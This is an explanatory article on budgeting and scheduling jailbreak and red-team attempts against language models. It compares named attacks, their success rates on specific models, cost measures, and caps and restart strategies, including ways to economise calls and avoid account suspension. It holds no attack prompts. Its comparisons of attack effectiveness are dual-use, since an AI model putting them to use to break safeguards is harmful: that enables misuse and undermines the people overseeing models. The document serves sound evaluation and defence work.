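# Scheduling red-team and jailbreak attempts against AI models under a limited budget

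## What has to be scheduled, and for what purpose

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out where it fails. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a fraud or a weapon, and red-teamers try to get the forbidden answer anyway. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. People can write the prompts by hand, a program can generate them, or people can write a first set that a program expands. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or staging a request so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse.

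In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. The report is AISI's first public overview and draws on two years of testing leading models (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). For some models, though, jailbreaks are taking longer to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

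Scheduling deals with the cost of running known attacks, which is separate from the cost of inventing them. A tester has a set of these attacks, a list of harmful requests, and only enough money to try a fraction of the combinations.

### The parts of a test

The *target* is the model under test together with any safety filters around it. The definition includes filters because developers now rely on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A jailbreak that works on the model alone but is blocked by the filter has failed against the target. The same model with two different filters therefore counts as two targets.

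A *goal* is one harmful request that testers try to get the target model to fulfil, such as writing a guide to setting up a phishing website. Testers usually take their goals from published lists, which vary in quality. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread ten goals that an earlier study had classified as political activities forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven to be borderline and two to be plainly allowed. A tester would learn nothing from attempts on those last two, because they would succeed at once.

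An *attack* is one method of rephrasing or staging a goal, and an *attack library* is the fixed set of attacks the tester chooses from. An *attempt* applies one attack to one goal. Some attacks need a single response from the target and others need dozens, so some attempts use more resources than others. The *budget* is whatever limit the tester sets on the total resources used, and the *scheduler* is the rule that decides which attempt comes next and when an attempt stops.

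A *judge*, sometimes a person but more often another model, decides whether a response counts as a failure of the target. Judges make mistakes, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm those mistakes do. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge mostly misses real failures of one target and mostly raises false alarms on the other. If the tester stops working on a goal once the judge reports a success, a false alarm also ends work on that goal before any attack has succeeded.

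The main number reported is usually the *attack success rate* (ASR), which can mean the share of goals that succeed or the share of attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates the confusion with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is what a user of the model would encounter.

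### From single attacks to libraries

Most jailbreak papers use their own attack, goals and judge. For years, a tester who wanted to compare two attacks had to rebuild both by hand, and newer attacks were out by the time the code worked. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated turning a paper into working code. One AI agent reads the paper and writes a specification, a second writes the program, and a third checks the program line by line against the specification and sends it back if anything is missing or different. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average. The resulting library has 30 attacks, 22 built with the original code at hand and 8 from the paper alone.

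Fang and colleagues reran each copied attack under the conditions of its original paper and found success rates that were, on average, 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That average makes the copies look somewhat more accurate than they are. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, with a typical gap of 5.7 points, and the extra repair pass went only to attacks that had fallen more than ten points short, not to any that overshot. The copies are accurate enough to tell a strong attack from a weak one, but not to rank two attacks a few points apart with confidence.

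The team then ran all 30 attacks against ten models, using the same goals and judge for each. No attack was best on every model, so a tester has to decide which to run first. On GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded on 29.5% of goals on average, but individual rates ranged from 0% (six attacks) to 94%. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 reached 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B looked like the safest of the ten, with an average of about 9% and half the attacks never succeeding, yet one attack succeeded on 82% of goals and another on 51%. A tester who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would miss both of those about seven times in ten. None of the ten models is among today's strongest, so the rates are dated.

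### The size of the problem, and its formal statement

Trying each of 30 attacks on each of 100 goals takes 3,000 attempts against one target. Three models, each tested under four defence settings (no added defence, or one of three different ones), make twelve targets and 36,000 attempts if each combination is run once. One run may not be enough, because models sample their answers at random and an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. Running each combination five times brings the total to 180,000. A budget of five attempts per goal on each target allows only 6,000 attempts, a sixth of the number needed to run every combination once.

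*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the study that formalised the problem, treats it as a question of order. Fix a target and a library of N attacks. For a goal *q* and an attack *a*, let s(q, a) be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The scheduler puts the attacks in an order a₁, a₂, and so on, and the tester works down the list until one succeeds or until K attempts are gone. The best order is the one that maximises

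Pr[ s(q, aₖ) = 1 for at least one k ≤ K ].

*Success@K* measures this probability over a set of goals, as the share of goals on which at least one of the first K attempts succeeds.

Success rates alone, even perfectly accurate ones, are not always enough to find the best schedule, because different attacks often break the same goals. Suppose that one attack breaks 60 goals out of 100, a second breaks 55 of those same 60, and a third breaks only 20, all among the 40 that remain. With K = 2, the two attacks with the highest success rates break 60 goals between them, while the first and third break 80. Success rates would be enough if attacks succeeded independently of one another, with known probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance that all K attempts fail would then be the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K), and the tester would minimize it by choosing the K attacks with the highest rates.

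Success@K is also unaffected by the order of the first K attempts, since a goal broken on the fifth attempt counts the same as one broken on the first. But order does affect how many attempts are used. Work on a goal stops at the first success, so starting with the attack most likely to succeed saves attempts.

The formula determines which attack to try on a given goal. The tester also has to choose the goals and decide when to give up on each one. The formal problem takes both as given, with the goals arriving in some order and each getting at most K attempts. Suppose K = 5 and the first attempt succeeds on 40 of 100 goals. That leaves 160 unused attempts from those 40 goals, and the objective doesn't specify how to use them. The tester could use them on goals that have already withstood five attempts, on goals outside the original list, or on the 40 broken goals to find other attacks that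 work. Which of these is sensible depends on what the test is for.

### Three aims that pull apart

Sometimes the tester only needs to succeed once on each goal, using as little of the budget as possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof", because one harmful answer shows that the target can produce it and a second adds little. The tester therefore tries the strongest attack first and stops working on a goal after the first success. Success@K is a good metric for this aim.

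Estimating how often the target fails is a different task, and a clever schedule makes it harder. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a goal on which each response has a 1% chance of being harmful. If an attack samples 392 responses, as one published attack did, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, but the target's failure rate is still 1%. Kaur adds that a failure rate never describes the model alone, because it also depends on the procedure that drew out the failures, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. To estimate a rate, the tester therefore has to fix the procedure in advance and choose attempts by a known rule, including attempts that look unlikely to succeed.

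Independent trials are harder to obtain when a schedule adapts to earlier results. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if each prompt is shaped by the answer to the one before. Each independent trial requires restarting the whole procedure with a new operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Few budgets allow many restarts.

The remaining aim is to find as many different kinds of failure as possible. *Failure coverage* is the share of the target's distinct kinds of failure that the test has found. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers testing DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, used visual synonyms to get past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Another picture made the same way would have told OpenAI very little, whereas finding a different kind of weakness would have been worth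 many failed attempts. No schedule over a fixed list of goals can find every kind of failure. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, a fault that a tester who scores only the listed harmful requests could easily miss.

An invented example shows how much the aims differ. It has four attacks, six goals and three kinds of failure, and for simplicity, repeating an attempt always gives the same result.

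| Attack | Weakness it exploits | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 | G6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play A | fictional framing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Role-play B | fictional framing | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Code format | structured input | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Scrambled text | disguised wording | yes | – | – | – | – | – |

A tester who wants to break every goal in as few attempts as possible runs role-play A on all six, breaks five, and then runs role-play B on G6. This takes seven attempts. Only a tester who already knew the results could do it in six, by starting G6 with role-play B. The same seven attempts are close to useless for the other purposes. Six of the seven succeeded (86%), but only 11 of the 24 combinations in the whole grid succeed (46%). Every success also exploits the fictional framing. If a developer repaired that one weakness, the target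 could still be broken on G1 and G2, and the test would not have revealed this because work on both goals stopped after the first success.

A tester who wants variety can find all three weaknesses in as few as three attempts by trying role-play A and scrambled text on G1, then code format on G2. This leaves four of the six goals untested.

To estimate the failure rate, the tester could draw seven of the 24 combinations at random. The share of successes would average 46%, which is the true rate across all 24, but with only seven attempts, any single draw may be far from it. On average, the seven attempts would break fewer than three of the six goals, and they would miss the code-format weakness about 70% of the time.

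## How the budget is counted

In the examples so far, every attempt has counted equally against the budget, but five attempts per goal could mean five answers from the target or several hundred, depending on the attack.

The same problem makes published results hard to compare. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated attack called AutoDAN-Turbo against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and succeeded on 90.8% of goals within ten attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attack against the same model and succeeded on 92% of goals within 100 calls to the target. An attempt can take many calls, so these results don't show which test called the target more.

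### Nine units

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often the tester applies an attack to a goal | How much work each attempt takes |
| Target calls | Responses from the target | Work done by other models, length of responses |
| Attacker-model calls | Drafts from a model that writes the prompts | Size of that model, load on the target |
| Judge calls | Verdicts on responses | Time people spend checking those verdicts |
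| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Differences in price and size between models |
| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic that the models perform | Rate limits, human work |
| Money | The total bill | Which resource ran short, changes in price |
| Elapsed time | How long the test lasts | How many machines or people worked in parallel |
| Human hours | Labour | Skill, and whatever software did alongside |

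Tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually charge, matter most when an attack is a conversation, because the target processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, ten separate prompts and one ten-turn conversation both use ten target calls, but the target processes 5,000 tokens for the separate prompts and 27,500 for the conversation.

Elapsed time depends on how many attempts can run at once. If each of the 36,000 attempts in the earlier example takes ten seconds, running them one after another takes 100 hours, while running them over 100 parallel connections takes one hour. But extra connections don't speed up work on a single goal when the attack writes each prompt in reply to the target's last answer.

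It makes sense to count whatever will run out first. An outside tester often runs out of access to the target first, because providers limit how fast customers can send requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones. A developer testing its own model doesn't face these limits and is more likely to run short of computing time or of people to check the judge.

### Success within a fixed number of calls

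He and colleagues count target calls. Take n goals and a cap of B calls on each. Let sᵢ(B) be 1 if at least one of the first B responses on goal i succeeds, and 0 if none does. The success rate at that budget is

ASR@B = [s₁(B) + s₂(B) + … + sₙ(B)] / n.

Calculating this for every budget from one call up to B gives the *ASR-budget curve*. The curve never falls, because a goal that breaks within five calls has also broken within six.

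To measure how quickly the successes come, let cᵢ(B) be the number of the first successful call on goal i, or B if no call succeeds. *Average target calls* is the mean of these numbers:

ATC_B = [c₁(B) + c₂(B) + … + cₙ(B)] / n.

Here is an invented example with two attacks, five goals and a cap of ten calls. Each cell gives the first call that succeeds.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 | G4 | G5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
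| Attack X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | none |
| Attack Y | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

With a budget of four calls, X has broken three goals and Y only one, so ASR@4 is 60% for X and 20% for Y. At six calls, both have reached 60%. At ten calls, Y has broken all five goals and X four. A tester who reported only one budget could make either attack look better by choosing which budget to report.

X uses 1 + 2 + 4 + 9 + 10 = 26 calls, an average of 5.2 per goal, and Y uses 29, an average of 5.8. X is more efficient by this measure, although it breaks fewer goals. Y is more efficient when calls are divided by successes, with 5.8 calls per broken goal compared with 6.5 for X.

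Average target calls also depends heavily on the cap. If the tester raises the cap to 100 and X still never breaks G5, X's average rises from 5.2 to 23.2 while its success rate stays at 80%. The average can be calculated from the curve, because a goal uses call b + 1 only if the first b calls have failed. ATC_B is therefore the sum of 1 − ASR@b for b from 0 to B − 1, taking ASR@0 as zero. Readers with the full curve can also calculate the average for any smaller cap, but they can't recover the curve from the average alone.

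### Eleven attacks with the same allowance

He et al. allowed each of 11 published attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per goal. Three of the attacks are sets of five or eight fixed templates, which run out before 100 calls. One, Best-of-N, sends randomly altered copies of the same request until one works. The other seven use an attacker model to write or revise prompts. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two open models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b) and GPT-4o. The goals came from two public lists, HarmBench (200 goals) and JailbreakBench (100).

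Every response from the target counted as one call, including refusals, blocked answers and responses generated during the attack's warm-up. A batch of ten answers counted as ten calls. Counting it as one would make an attack that samples in batches of ten appear to use a tenth as many calls as it does.

The ranking depended on the budget. In the TAP attack, an attacker model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B with the HarmBench goals, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100 calls. The gap was 34 of the 200 goals at five calls and only nine at 100. He and colleagues resampled the goals 2,000 times to see how much the curves moved, and they warn against reading a ranking into small gaps at a single budget. Their resampling reused the same responses, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they ran the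 attacks again.

Averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench show the same crossing:

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 47.8% |
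| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

Among the eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, PAIR, which revises one prompt at a time, ranked last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Ranking attacks by their success at 100 calls would therefore be a poor way to choose them for a test that allows five.

Results vary widely between targets, which the averages don't show. With 100 calls per HarmBench goal, Best-of-N beat TAP 71.0% to 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b but lost 54.5% to 85.0% on GPT-4o. Results also depend on the attacker model. When He and colleagues replaced one small attacker model with another of similar size, average success on JailbreakBench changed by as much as 10.8 points with the same target-call budget.

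Simple attacks did well. The best set of templates broke 90.7% of HarmBench goals on average with at most eight calls per goal, and no other attack except ReNeLLM did as well with 100. But counting target calls leaves out the time people had already spent writing those templates. The advantage also shrank on newer models. He and colleagues gave four of the attacks 20 calls per goal against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a different judge that accepted only the most complete answers. The templates averaged about 18%, Best-of-N 7%, TAP 35.0% and ReNeLLM 35.3%. ReNeLLM had led by a wide margin at every budget on the older models, but here it was level with TAP.

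### Counting two resources at once

ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it checks each draft and may send it back to the attacker model several times before calling the target. To account for this extra work, He and colleagues picked a success rate, found the smallest target-call budget at which each attack reached it, and recorded the average number of attacker-model calls at that budget. An attack is *Pareto-efficient* if no other attack makes fewer calls of one kind without making more of the other.

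These are the results for 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench goals. AutoDAN, the seventh attack that uses an attacker model, never reached 60%.

| Attack | Target-call budget | Average attacker calls | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.46 | yes |
| TAP | 8 | 16.59 | yes |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.48 | yes |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.14 | yes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.22 | no |
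| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.61 | no |

The choice among the four efficient attacks depends on how much a target call costs relative to an attacker call. PAIR makes about one attacker call for each target call, so its 7.14 attacker calls imply roughly seven target calls on average, well under its cap of 13. On that assumption, ReNeLLM is cheaper than PAIR whenever a target call costs more than about 1.7 attacker calls. This will usually be true when a small open model attacks a large commercial one, but it may not be when a developer uses its strongest model to attack a small one.

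At 90% success, only two efficient attacks remained. ReNeLLM needed a budget of four target calls and an average of 30.34 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed a budget of 82 target calls and an average of 19.97 attacker calls. These figures somewhat understate the calls ReNeLLM needs, because the attacker count excludes calls to the separate model that checks its drafts.

### The case for counting computation

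*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the whole budget in floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The approach builds on the *work factor* in computer security, the effort an adversary must spend to break a system. No system is unbreakable, so a defender tries to make breaking it take more effort than it is worth. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations. The total for one step of an attack is the sum of this figure over all the models involved, including the judge.

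This method includes work that a count of target calls leaves out. One of the three attacks uses the target's internal gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would affect the output. At each step, it tests 128 candidate prompts inside the model and then generates one answer. If only answers are counted, that step uses as much of the budget as trying one template.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the three attacks on ten open models for up to ten steps per goal. They plotted the share of goals broken against the average computation used, and recorded how much computation each attack needed to first reach 50%. On HarmBench, a template attack broke 99% of goals on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 94% on one with 7 billion. From the smaller model to the larger, the computation this attack needed to reach 50% rose 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations.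 For the gradient-based attack it rose 20-fold, from 20 to about 400 trillion. On one safety-trained model, the computation needed for the template attack also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so an equal budget for every goal would test some categories much more weakly than others.

Including the judge's computation distorts these totals. With the average lengths Ehghaghi and colleagues report, an 8-billion-parameter target uses about 4 trillion operations to answer one template, and a judge of the same size uses about 32 trillion to assess the answer. Most of the measured effort is then the tester's scoring, which a real attacker could replace by reading the answer.

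The absolute figures also call for caution. By the same formula, a single template step on that target takes more than 30 trillion operations, yet the reported compute for reaching 50% on an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training is 9.2 trillion. The ratios look more reliable, since Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the gradient-based attack used 6.4 times as much compute as the templates on this model, and the formula gives a ratio of about seven for one step of each.

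He and colleagues object that nobody outside the developer knows how much computation a closed model uses. *Risk Under Pressure* tested no closed frontier models and leaves them to future work. He and colleagues also argue that the resources an attack uses are not interchangeable. Two attacks can use the same total computation while one sends the target a single prompt and the other sends a hundred. Only the second is likely to get the tester's account suspended, and saving computation on the tester's own machine would not restore the account.

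Both objections apply strongly to an outside tester but only weakly to a developer, who knows the model's size and controls access to it. Reporting separate counts of target, attacker and judge calls, with their token lengths, would serve both the tester and the developer. Anyone who knows the models' sizes or prices can later convert these counts into operations or money, but the separate counts can't be recovered from a single total.

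### Folding the cost into the score

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed keeping the familiar success rate and taking something off for repeated calls, since each call gives the target's operator another chance to notice the attack. A failure scores 0. A success scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the attack may use. Success on the first call scores 1, success halfway to the limit 0.95, and success at the limit 0.8. Averaging over goals gives the discounted success rate.

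The tests covered three attacks on three small open models. The single-step attack's scores necessarily stayed the same. The gradient-based attack, with a limit of 250 steps, had its score fall from 54.0% to 45.3% on one model. PAIR's score, with a limit of 20, fell from 17% to 13.6% on the same model, from 31% to 24.8% on the second, and from 60% to 48% on the third.

All three of PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 0.8 times the original, the largest discount possible. Menon and Cheng report that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their runs, so the discount reflects how long they let it run rather than how soon it could have succeeded. Dividing by each attack's own limit causes another problem, because PAIR lost a fifth of its score over 20 iterations while the gradient-based attack lost only about 15% with a limit of 250. An ASR-budget curve shows how much budget each success took, without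 anyone having to choose a penalty.

Miah and colleagues use a ratio instead. They divide the average effort per goal by the success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak, then compare that figure with and without a defence. Effort means conversation turns for some attacks and attempts, iterations or reformulations for others, so the comparison works only within one attack. The ratio is also unstable when successes are rare. Their defence increased the effort per success 122-fold for one attack, but that attack's 1.7% success rate on 120 goals amounts to only two successes, and one fewer would have roughly doubled the figure.

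### Budgets for conversations

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 159 HarmBench goals to test five attacks that unfold over a conversation, a type He and colleagues did not test. It counted the budget in *interactions*. An interaction is one exchange with the target, together with the drafting and judging around it. In the abundant setting, each attack kept its original configuration, with up to 50 interactions per goal. In the limited setting, all five had at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing.

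The table gives success rates under the abundant budget, then the limited one. The last column is the average change over the four targets, in percentage points.

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 → 79.3 | 24.1 → 24.8 | 72.3 → 73.0 | 61.0 → 57.9 | +0.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 → 79.3 | 71.1 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 93.1 → 88.7 | −4.4 |
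| Chain of Attack | 92.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 45.9 | 97.5 → 84.3 | 83.7 → 62.9 | −20.3 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 → 71.7 | 56.6 → 31.8 | 89.9 → 69.2 | 76.6 → 45.3 | −23.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 → 30.8 | 35.2 → 15.1 | 59.8 → 23.9 | 52.2 → 25.2 | −29.3 |

The attacks that search most lost the most under the limited budget. ActorBreaker and XTeaming can abandon a conversation and start again from a different opening, and Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly. The limited budget restricted these options, and each attack's score fell by at least 12 points on every target. XTeaming beat Crescendo on all four models under the abundant budget, but only on GPT-5 under the limited one. The limited setting changed the interactions, retries and restarts together, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drops. Crescendo gained five points on GPT-4o with the smaller budget, which suggests that differences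 of a few points may be due to chance.

The judge mattered even more for some attacks. These percentages rely on each attack's own judge, and some judges were lenient. When Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if three judges agreed, Foot-in-the-Door's rate on GPT-4o under the limited budget fell from 79.3% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell from 79.3% to 67.3%. The choice of judge can therefore change both an attack's budget curve and how it compares with other attacks given the same number of interactions.

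### Budgets in official reports

Government testers tend to report effort as time. The 40-fold rise in expert effort that AISI found between two models is a rise in the time spent. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release about the same research, describes it as a rise from minutes to several hours. Neither description includes how many prompts the experts sent or how much of the work they had automated.

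The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on what the testers ask for. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. That 30-fold difference within one model is nearly as large as the difference AISI found between two. The talk also gives a range of about 30 minutes to about five hours across the latest models from different providers. A figure in hours is therefore hard to interpret without the category of request.

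Developers are more likely to count attempts, but they don't all report results at the same number. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, which covers what the two companies published about their earlier models, lists an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at 100. It finds no figures at 100 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5, o3 and o1. OpenAI's single-attempt results can't be compared with Anthropic's 63.0%, and even the two companies' single-attempt figures come from different attacks. Estimating OpenAI's missing figures from its single-attempt results is a separate forecasting problem.

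One company's tests may not share a unit either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. An automated attacker's attempts are easy to count, whereas people in a bug bounty spend hours and vary widely in skill. To compare AISI's hours with Anthropic's attempts, a reader would need to know how many attempts an expert makes in an hour, which neither set of figures includes.

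Even a large total can leave the budget per request unclear. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, reports four families of attack, 7,826 harmful requests and "hundreds of thousands" of attempts. That phrase could mean anything from 200,000 to 900,000 attempts, or between 26 and 115 per request over the two models together. If each attempt were one target call, then going by He and colleagues' averages, a tester would probably do better with TAP at 26 calls per goal and with Best-of-N at 115.

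## Limits that stop one attempt from holding up the rest

A budget of 26 or 115 calls per goal is only an average. Without limits, a few attempts can use most of the calls and leave other goals untested. An attempt can also hold up the others without using any calls, for example when a program waits for an answer that never comes.

| What goes wrong | Effect on other attempts | Control |
|---|---|---|
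| An attack keeps revising its prompt and never succeeds | It uses up the shared budget | Cap on calls, tokens or money per attempt |
| A call hangs | The next attempt can't start | Timeout, parallel workers |
| The provider rejects calls that come too fast | Every attempt on the same account slows down | Limit on retries, fewer simultaneous calls |
| The program crashes | Unfinished attempts stop and unsaved results disappear | Saved progress that the tester can resume |
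| Attempts share a conversation, files or memory | One attempt changes the result of another | Isolated sessions |

Testers can get many of these controls from open-source tools. AISI's Inspect is a general framework for testing models, Microsoft's PyRIT runs attacks against them, and NVIDIA's garak scans them for known weaknesses.

### Capping a search that never succeeds

Suppose ten goals share 100 calls. Seven break on the fourth call and three never break, but the tester doesn't know which are which. Without a cap on calls per goal, an unbreakable goal at the top of the list uses all 100 calls. In a random order, the tester breaks fewer than two goals on average before getting stuck on an unbreakable one.

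| Schedule | Calls used | Goals broken |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, unbreakable goal first | 100 | 0 |
| Cap of 3 calls per goal | 30 | 0 |
| Cap of 10 calls per goal | 58 | 7 |
| Growing caps of 1, 2 and 4, restarting each time | 70 | 7 |
| Growing caps of 1, 2 and 4, resuming each time | 40 | 7 |
| One call per goal in rotation | 40 | 7 |

A cap of ten uses 7 × 4 = 28 calls on the breakable goals and 3 × 10 = 30 on the others, in any order. A cap of three stops work on each breakable goal one call too soon. Rotation breaks all seven in the fourth round and leaves 60 calls, enough for 20 more on each unbroken goal. But it would be a bad choice for a tester with only 30 calls, because it breaks nothing in the first three rounds. Working down the list with a cap of ten could break all seven by call 28 if they came first.

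Growing caps are useful when the tester doesn't know how many calls a goal needs. With ten attempts, caps of 1, 2 and 4 use 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 calls if each round starts the attempts afresh, or 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 if each round continues where the last one stopped. Doubling the cap limits the waste even with restarts. If a goal needs n calls in a row, the earlier rounds use fewer than 2n calls on it, so it breaks within 3n calls in total.

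Testers can usually resume a conversation by resending the saved transcript with the next message. Long gaps can make this expensive, because providers charge less for text they processed recently and still hold in a cache. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* gives the lifetime of Anthropic's cache as five minutes. In an example price list for Inspect, cached input to Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs a twentieth of the normal price. If each call takes ten seconds and the tester rotates through 100 goals one at a time, about 17 minutes pass between calls on the same goal, so the discount is lost. Rotating within groups of 20 goals cuts the gap to just over three minutes, which is short enough to keep the discount.

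The right cap also depends on the attack. In He and colleagues' tests, PAIR broke almost nothing on its first call, so a cap of one would waste nearly all its calls. Very long runs can also waste calls. Of the goals that Best-of-N had not broken after 50 calls, 31% broke during the next 50, which is less than 1% per call. A tester who wants to break as many goals as possible and still has untried ones should move on long before then.

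A tester who wants to estimate a failure rate needs a different rule. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch proposes sampling each test item until its estimate is precise or stable enough, and sampling more cautiously as measured performance approaches zero. That caution is needed because, under the cap of three, ten goals with no successes look the same whether they are unbreakable or would break on the next call. According to UK AISI, the items must also be in random order, or the early estimates will be biased.

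The same choice arises within a single attack that explores several lines of approach. A depth-first search follows one line to its end before trying another, while a breadth-first search advances all of them a step at a time. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 50 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, depth-first search averaged 10.6 queries and breadth-first search 7.9. Depth-first search also had a heavier tail of runs with high query counts.

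Of the three tools, Inspect documents the widest range of caps. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* lists caps on the messages, model responses, tokens, money and time that one *sample* (a single test item, here one attempt) may use. A token cap can count all tokens, only those the models write, or a weighted mix. In conversations, a cap on all tokens runs out quickly. A $2 cap keeps 100 attempts to about $200, but because it applies to each sample separately, money left over from an easy goal doesn't go to a harder one.

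To move budget from one attempt to another, the tester has to write a scheduler. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a hook that runs before each sample, can skip that sample based on earlier scores, and records what it skipped. UK AISI's *Sample Sources* describes a feature that lets a program create new samples from the results so far. A tester could use it to give a larger cap to goals that no attempt has achieved yet.

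Microsoft's PyRIT lets users cap the number of turns in a conversation, while NVIDIA's garak mostly limits the number of prompts. *Configuring garak* gives defaults of five responses per prompt and a preferred limit of 256 prompts per *probe*, garak's unit of testing, for a total of 1,280 responses per probe. The prompt limit applies only to probes that adjust their own number of prompts. The *CLI reference for garak* lists no command-line option for capping total calls, tokens, cost or running time.

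### Restarting from scratch

Some attempts fail because they open with an approach that the target will never accept. More calls in the same conversation don't help, but a fresh start might. ActorBreaker and XTeaming, two of the conversation attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, can restart this way.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out how often to restart in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer but takes a random time to reach it. Assume that every fresh start is an independent draw from the same distribution of running times, and let F(t) be the chance that a run succeeds within t calls. If the tester stops every run at t calls and starts again, the expected total is

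E(t) = [(1 − F(0)) + (1 − F(1)) + … + (1 − F(t − 1))] / F(t).

The numerator is the average number of calls per run, calculated in the same way as average target calls, and the denominator is the chance that a run succeeds. A tester who knows F can do no better than to use the t that minimizes E(t) for every run. Suppose a quarter of fresh starts succeed on the second call and the rest never succeed. Stopping each run at two calls then takes an average of 2 ÷ ¼ = 8 calls to get a success. Without restarts, three attempts in four would go on forever.

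Testers rarely know F, so Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also gave a sequence of run lengths that works for any distribution:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension repeats the sequence so far once, then adds a run twice as long as the longest one. This divides the calls equally among the run lengths. The first 15 runs use 32 calls, eight for each length (1, 2, 4 and 8).

Let ℓ be the expected number of calls with the best fixed cutoff. The sequence is guaranteed to need at most 192 ℓ (log₂ ℓ + 5) calls on average. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that, for some distributions, any sequence chosen without knowing F must need more calls than ℓ by a factor that grows with log ℓ. In the example, where ℓ is 8, the sequence takes about 16 calls on average, twice the best possible. The guaranteed upper limit is 12,288 calls, which is useless for planning a test of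 a few hundred calls, even though the sequence may do well in such a test.

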